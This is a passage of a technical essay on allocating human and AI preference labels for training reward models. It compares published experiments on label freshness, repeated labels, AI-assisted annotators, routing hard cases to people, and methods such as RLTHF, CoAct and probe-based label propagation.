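However, a developer with only 44,000 labels couldn't have collected that mixture, because the responses in the second and third stages came from systems that Anthropic had built with many more labels. The experiment shows that labels on better responses are more useful, but not that three rounds of 15,000 labels would beat one round of 44,000. Anthropic's team also suspected that the crowdworkers had improved during the project.

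Anthropic also tested how to divide a budget between types of prompt. It trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share about helpfulness from 0 to 100%, with the rest about harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one type did significantly worse than random guessing on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness, for example, presumably favours helpful answers to harmful requests. For large models, though, the exact split hardly mattered as long as both types were well represented. Meta similarly found that adding 10% helpfulness data improved Llama 2's safety reward model on pairs where both responses were safe. It therefore seems worth buying some labels for every important type of prompt, without worrying too much about the proportions.

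Anthropic found that reward model accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each doubling of the labels added about the same amount of accuracy. Meta's reward model accuracy was still rising after more than a million comparisons, but neither result shows whether the last labels were worth their price.

Meta also tested whether preference grades help. It changed the training loss so that the Llama 2 reward model had to score the winner much higher when annotators had called it significantly better. This raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and a stronger version of the change reached 62.9%. Meta dropped the change for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew, but the grades were still useful for deciding which pairs to discard.

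### Old and new labels for Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues report reward model accuracy by batch, which gives some idea of how quickly labels go out of date. Each time a batch arrived in late 2024, they retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on pairs taken from existing conversations.

| Latest batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
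|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Adding the October and November batches raised accuracy on the December pairs by only 4.4 points. Adding the December batch raised it by another 12.3 points. On pairs from live conversations between annotators and the characters, the reward models predicted later batches even less accurately, at 50–55%.

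Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the data and suggest that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. But the drop is surprisingly large for a few weeks. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward models on annotators who had supplied none of the training labels, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. Another possible explanation is that training and test pairs from the same batch shared characters or conversations, which would inflate the same-batch scores. The batches may also have differed in size. The table supports collecting labels regularly, but a developer shouldn't assume that ordinary assistants' labels become less useful this fast.

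The same team tested repeated labels by having three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user conversations. It then used different versions of these labels to train two kinds of reward model, one that scored each response separately and one that read both responses together. The table shows the models' accuracy on test pairs where all three annotators agreed.

| Labels used for training | Scoring responses separately | Reading both together |
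|---|---|---|
| None from this sample | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| All three labels per pair | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Only pairs with unanimous labels | 70.9% | 72.9% |

Collecting two extra labels on every pair made no clear difference, although it tripled the cost. Nie and colleagues didn't hold the total number of labels fixed, so they didn't test using the extra labels on new pairs instead. But if the extra labels added nothing, using them on new pairs could hardly have been worse. This is probably the most direct evidence from human preference labels for using one label per pair. The annotators were judging how engaging a response was, which is very subjective, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

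For testing, they recommend several labels per pair. With one random label per training pair, the reward model that scores responses separately improved by 4.1 points on the unanimous test pairs, but by only 1.2 points on test pairs with a single random label. If half of all pairs are unanimous, 3,000 labels give either 3,000 single-label test pairs or, at three labels per pair, 500 unanimous ones. The random error is about 2.4 times as large with 500 pairs, but the measured improvement was about 3.5 times as large, so the unanimous set would still be better at detecting it. Dorner and Hardt analysed majority votes on every item and didn't drop the contested ones, so this doesn't contradict their result. However, unanimous pairs are the easy ones, so a reward model could improve on them without getting any better at close calls.

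### Refreshing prompts

Companies can also refresh the prompts they use in reinforcement learning without collecting new labels, because the reward model scores the responses. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In tests on real users, the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user, and the average share of periods in which people used the characters was 1.6% higher.

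Apple reports gains from choosing these prompts differently. It trained a separate reward model to predict where human labels would be consistent with the model's own scores, and picked the most consistent prompts from each group of similar ones. Compared with the previous text-only prompt set, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 7% and overall satisfaction among human graders by 1.3–2.0%. The old and new sets may have differed in other ways, so the selection method may not account for the whole gain. Apple's approach is nearly the opposite of sending annotators the most uncertain pairs. Uncertain cases can be worth labeling and still be bad for training with a reward model that is probably wrong about them.

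Meta optimised version 12 of its characters too hard against the labels it had. The new version's responses scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time under a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time under one trained on internal conversations. In the test on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning, so the policy changes less before annotators see its new responses.

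## How stronger models and AI labels change the balance

Better models change four things that affect how far a labelling budget goes: how much two responses differ in quality, how varied the responses are, how long they take to judge, and how cheaply an AI can judge them instead. Researchers have measured parts of all four, but their effect on a budget is mostly inferred, because nobody seems to have repeated a budget experiment on successive generations of models.

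### Smaller gaps between responses

As a model improves, two of its responses to the same prompt are more likely to be about equally good. For example, near ties became more common over Meta's 14 batches of Llama 2 labels, although that was one family of models in 2023.

Suppose the typical margin falls from 2 to 0.4. At a margin of 2, a majority of three annotators picks the better response about 96% of the time. At 0.4, it takes about 65 votes to reach 95%. That seems to call for far more votes per pair, but mistakes on near ties cost little. The expected loss is the chance of choosing the worse response times the margin:

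| Margin | Votes | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 65 | 5% | 0.02 |

At a margin of 2, the two extra votes save about 0.08 each. At a margin of 0.4, the 64 extra votes save about 0.002 each, so settling near ties is rarely worth the money.

Small preferences can still be worth learning. A policy that is better by 0.4 on every prompt beats its predecessor 60% of the time. A reward model can learn a slight preference, such as one for clearer opening sentences, from one vote on each of 65 pairs, and those votes cover 65 prompts instead of one. Smaller gaps therefore favour more prompts and pairs over more votes per pair.

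The total number of labels may also have to rise. If two responses differ in one feature and that difference shrinks to a fifth of its size, reducing the margin from 2 to 0.4, each label provides about an eleventh as much information about the feature's weight.

Real near ties may be less extreme than this example. People in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 59% for pairs in which they had first called one response "slightly better", which corresponds to a margin of about 0.9 if their two verdicts were independent. At that margin, the majority of 13 votes is right about 95% of the time. Gaps could be larger on long tasks, because one attempt may succeed while another fails completely.

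### Less varied responses

Training can also make a model's responses more alike. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers to each maths or physics problem and found that the share matching the most common answer rose steadily over four rounds of training. That is good if the most common answer is right, but comparing two identical answers teaches the model very little.

Developers can restore some variety when they sample responses. In the Google DeepMind experiment on online labelling, Asghari and colleagues drew each token at random from the model's five most likely ones when collecting labels, so that a choice between two responses would be informative. When testing the policy, they always took the most likely token.

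If responses to the same prompt differ less, the nested sampling rule favours fewer comparisons per prompt, unless annotators' verdicts also become noisier. We can infer from the theory that it then makes sense to spend more on new prompts and on responses from several models, and less on extra samples from one policy.

### Larger policies and a fixed reward model

Hou and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three maths, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the policy being larger than the reward model can't be the whole explanation.

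Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model hold back training. If so, a stronger policy needs better or fresher labels, which favors more rounds. But the larger policies may instead have had less room to improve. The experiment also dates from 2024, didn't vary the number of human labels, and measured gains on tasks with checkable answers.

Asghari and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that RLHF improves much with more data. Their own policies kept improving with up to 200,000 simulated labels, particularly when the labels were on fresh responses. But those policies all had 9 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether fresh labels would restore the gains for larger ones.

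### Longer work takes longer to judge

Annotators increasingly judge reports, spreadsheets and presentations instead of short answers. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on average on each comparison of such documents. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, comparing two long answers took seven minutes. At $125 an hour, the lower rate for lawyers in JudgmentBench, one GDPval comparison would cost as much as about 400 crowdworker comparisons did in 2023.

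These times come from different people doing different tasks. No published study seems to have timed the same annotators on the outputs of successive models, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to better models and how much to harder tasks.

There is also no clear trend in how often people agree. *GDPval*'s experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators did in 2022. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, agreement between people was close to 80%. Agreement seems to depend more on what people have to decide than on which generation of models they are judging. *MKA* (2026) also covers professional work, but its raters only check whether a document meets specific criteria, such as containing the right calculated value, and they almost always agree. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used AI judges to compare AI and expert work on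 GDPval tasks.

| What the judges decided | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better (InstructGPT, 2022) | 73% | – |
| Which response is better (*TaP*) | Nearly 80% | About 80%, up to 90% |
| Which work product is better (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |
| Whether AI work matches or beats an expert's (*Joules-to-GDP*) | – | 72%, on 32 comparisons |
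| Whether work meets a specific criterion (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 96.2% |

With only 32 comparisons, the true figure for *Joules-to-GDP* could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

When each judgment takes an hour, a budget covers fewer pairs, so each judgment should yield as much information as possible. This makes ranking several outputs at once more attractive, as in the earlier example with a long document. If the request and its files take 30 minutes to read and each output takes 15, ranking four outputs gives about 2.5 times as much information per hour as comparing two.

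Experts could also spend their time writing criteria, which an AI can then apply to every later response. This works for checking facts but less well for judging overall quality. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experienced graders wrote their own checklists and often gave the same answer different scores. The correlation between automated and human scores was 0.54. Yang and colleagues, who recruited the lawyers for JudgmentBench, found that GPT-5.4's quality rankings correlated with people's at only 0.20 when both used rubrics and 0.38 when both compared drafts directly.

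### AI help for annotators

An AI assistant could make each human judgment faster or more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people whether sentences from Gemini's responses were factually accurate. They gave groups different kinds of help with 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about.

Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help made a significant difference. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

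The benefit didn't last. As raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice improved accuracy more than the AI's help did, so a developer may get more from keeping experienced annotators than from building them an assistant. But some of the improvement may have come from raters taking more care. They averaged 25 ratings an hour in the first experiment and 13 in the last set, though the last set also included conditions with AI help.

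Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested AI help for 416 human raters on 3,957 questions about factual claims, deception, unsafe actions and other matters. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. Unassisted groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right on only 20.6% of them. A second method, which split each question into smaller parts, had a similar effect with Gemini. Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed this drop.

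The raters weren't randomly assigned to conditions, and the questions had known answers, which most preference questions don't. Still, the result suggests that when people see an AI's opinion before labeling, their labels can partly reflect that opinion while costing as much as other human labels.

### What a cheap AI label is worth

AI labels were already 25 times cheaper than crowdworkers' in AlpacaFarm in 2023, and companies have since moved much of their feedback to AI judges and automatic checks. Xu, Parmar and colleagues provide a simple way to value these labels. Their theorem assumes that an AI flips the correct label at random with probability ε. Each AI label then counts as

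(1 − 2ε)²

of a perfect label. An AI that is right 75% of the time therefore needs four labels to match one perfect label.

Human labels aren't perfect either. If *GDPval*'s experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, their 71% agreement with each other means that each is right about 82% of the time. The automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which would make it right about 75% of the time. By the formula, one expert label is worth about 1.7 automated ones, but it takes more than an hour to produce.

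The main reason to pay for human labels is that AI labelers make systematic mistakes, which more AI labels can't average out. If their mistakes were random, paying a human expert would almost never make sense.

### Shared AI bias

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between human and AI errors. If every pair of AI judges had a correlation of 0.60, averaging any number of them would reduce error no more than averaging 1.7 independent judges. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every judge, but people faced the same questions and their errors overlapped less with the AIs' errors.

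Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this could be because they were accurate or because they shared the same tastes.

Pooling human and AI labels can hide the AI judges' bias. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, while AI judges prefer the longer one 70% of the time. If a developer combines 5,000 human labels with 100,000 AI labels, the longer answer wins 69% of the time.

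A small random sample of human labels is much more useful if the developer keeps it separate. With 400 human labels, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to show that people prefer shorter answers. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes this method for testing business software, where it calls expert time "the binding constraint". An AI judge scores every output, at least two people grade a random subset, and the difference between the human and AI scores is used to correct the AI's average. The method doesn't correct the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

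The bias is probably worst for people whose tastes differ from those the models learned. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, studied the internal activity of models as they processed preferred and rejected responses. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, pretrained models represented preferred and rejected responses differently. In versions with alignment training, the difference was much smaller or absent.

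Qwen 3 14B, acting as a judge, agreed with 71% of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback but only 47% of the human labels in the HH dataset. HH's labels are noisy, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result shows that success on AI-labelled data doesn't guarantee success with people.

### Giving people only the difficult cases

If AI labels are usually right, a developer can save human effort for the cases where they're wrong, but those cases are hard to find. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Where all five agreed, an AI judge giving a two-way verdict matched them 93% of the time, but AI judges did worse where people disagreed. The cases that are hard for AI are therefore often ones where human labels are noisy too.

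Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences to send to people. They sampled their fact-checker's verdict 50 times per sentence and sent the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which 62% or fewer of the samples agreed. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7% with the AI alone, 89.3% when people rated those 280 sentences, and 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's quotations, though some raters had more practice by then. People alone reached only 80.6%, even with majority votes.

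The improvement from 87.7% to 89.3% means about 30 more correctly labeled sentences. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, this took about 61 hours of work, or two hours per extra correct label. A developer might spend that much time correcting a test set, but would be unlikely to do so for ordinary training data.

Shi and colleagues had less success with routing. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of their questions correctly, and a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever Sonnet or the human group has it, would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best routing rule averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone, even though they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

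The likely reason is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. When one right answer was compared with one wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Jain and colleagues used a fact-checker trained for one task, and its confidence scores were fairly accurate. Routing may therefore work for a well-understood task but not as a general-purpose method.

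### RLTHF and CoAct

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied a similar idea to preference labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. If the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label on a pair, the label stays. If it strongly disagrees, the label is probably wrong and the method reverses it.
3. People label pairs where the reward model disagrees less strongly.
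4. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats.

The table shows results when people labelled only 6–7% of the pairs. Accuracy is how often a label or reward model matched the reference labels. The last three columns show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a DPO-trained policy over its starting point.

| Dataset | Human labels used | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, RLTHF | Win rate, GPT-4o labels | Win rate, RLTHF | Win rate, all reference labels |
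|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% | 49.2% | 58.1% | 55.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 62.3% | 60.2% |

RLTHF came close to the reference labels and produced slightly better policies. Which pairs humans labeled mattered a lot. When the same number of human labels went to random pairs, HH policies had a win rate of only 52.5%.

However, RLTHF used no new annotators. It took its "human" labels from the existing datasets, after training a reward model on all of them and reversing the 20–25% that contradicted that model's predictions. RLTHF's own reward model therefore had to match labels that another reward model had already cleaned, which is presumably easier than matching people. Because the cleaning used every human label in the dataset, a developer starting with unlabelled pairs shouldn't expect 6–7% to be enough.

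The experiment is more useful for showing how to combine human and AI labels. With GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on HH from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the experimenters neither counted each human label four times nor removed doubtful AI labels. A hundred thousand AI labels can easily outweigh a few thousand human corrections. Spreading the corrections over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once, but very small rounds brought no clear benefit.

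CoAct, the method from Xu, Parmar and colleagues, uses 300 outside labels per round, and the model labels the other pairs. The model answers each question eight times and treats its most common answer as the better one and its rarest as the worse one. Outside labels are used for questions where its answers vary, and for some confident answers to questions unlike those it has already answered correctly. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, 83% of the confident answers flagged this way were wrong, so this approach can find some confident mistakes. It would probably miss a bias that also affects ordinary questions.

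After four rounds, Llama-3-8B scored 43.6% on GSM8K with CoAct, 39.4% with the best rival selection rule and 34.6% with random selection. With only the outside labels CoAct chose, it scored 36.4%, and adding the model's own labels raised this to 41.2%. On a harder maths benchmark, the model's own labels added only 0.2 points, probably because its most common answer was often wrong.

CoAct got its outside labels from GPT-5, which had access to the answer key, so the paper doesn't show how much human effort a developer would save. A program could check most of these answers anyway.

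Xu, Parmar and colleagues also suggest that selection matters less for stronger models, but their results don't support this as a general claim. On GSM8K, the methods' final scores differed by 9.0 points for Llama-3-8B and only 1.3 for the stronger Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3 was already near the maximum score there. On the other two benchmarks, the differences were larger for Qwen3 than for Llama.

### Making 500 labels go further

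Galatolo and Beloucif propose a cheaper way to extend a small set of human labels. They use 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells preferred responses from rejected ones based on the model's internal activity. The probe then labels another 50,000 pairs, which they use to train the model with DPO.

On HH, they found that 500 labels used this way were worth between 1,000 and 2,500 ordinary ones. This held for four of the five models they tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, for which 1,000 ordinary labels worked slightly better than the 500. An AI judge compared the policies, and a small test with four human annotators found differences in the same direction.

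The probe helped even though it agreed with only 57–62% of HH's human labels. If it is right 60% of the time, each of its labels is worth 0.04 of a human label by the formula for random errors, so 50,000 of them are worth about 2,000 human labels. That is in the range Galatolo and Beloucif measured, but the match could be a coincidence, since the probe's errors are unlikely to be random.

The method can't replace a large human dataset for DPO, where policies trained on all 50,000 human labels clearly beat those trained on the probe's labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that tolerates noisy labels better, narrowed or reversed the gap in several tests. Training the probe on more than 500 labels brought smaller gains.

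Label propagation could be most useful for groups whose preferences AI judges don't share, because the 500 labels can come from the group itself. In most setups of a test on PRISM, policies trained on the probe's labels did at least as well as policies trained on all the human labels. However, the test measured how closely the policies' responses resembled reference answers, and the people whose preferences the dataset records didn't judge the responses.
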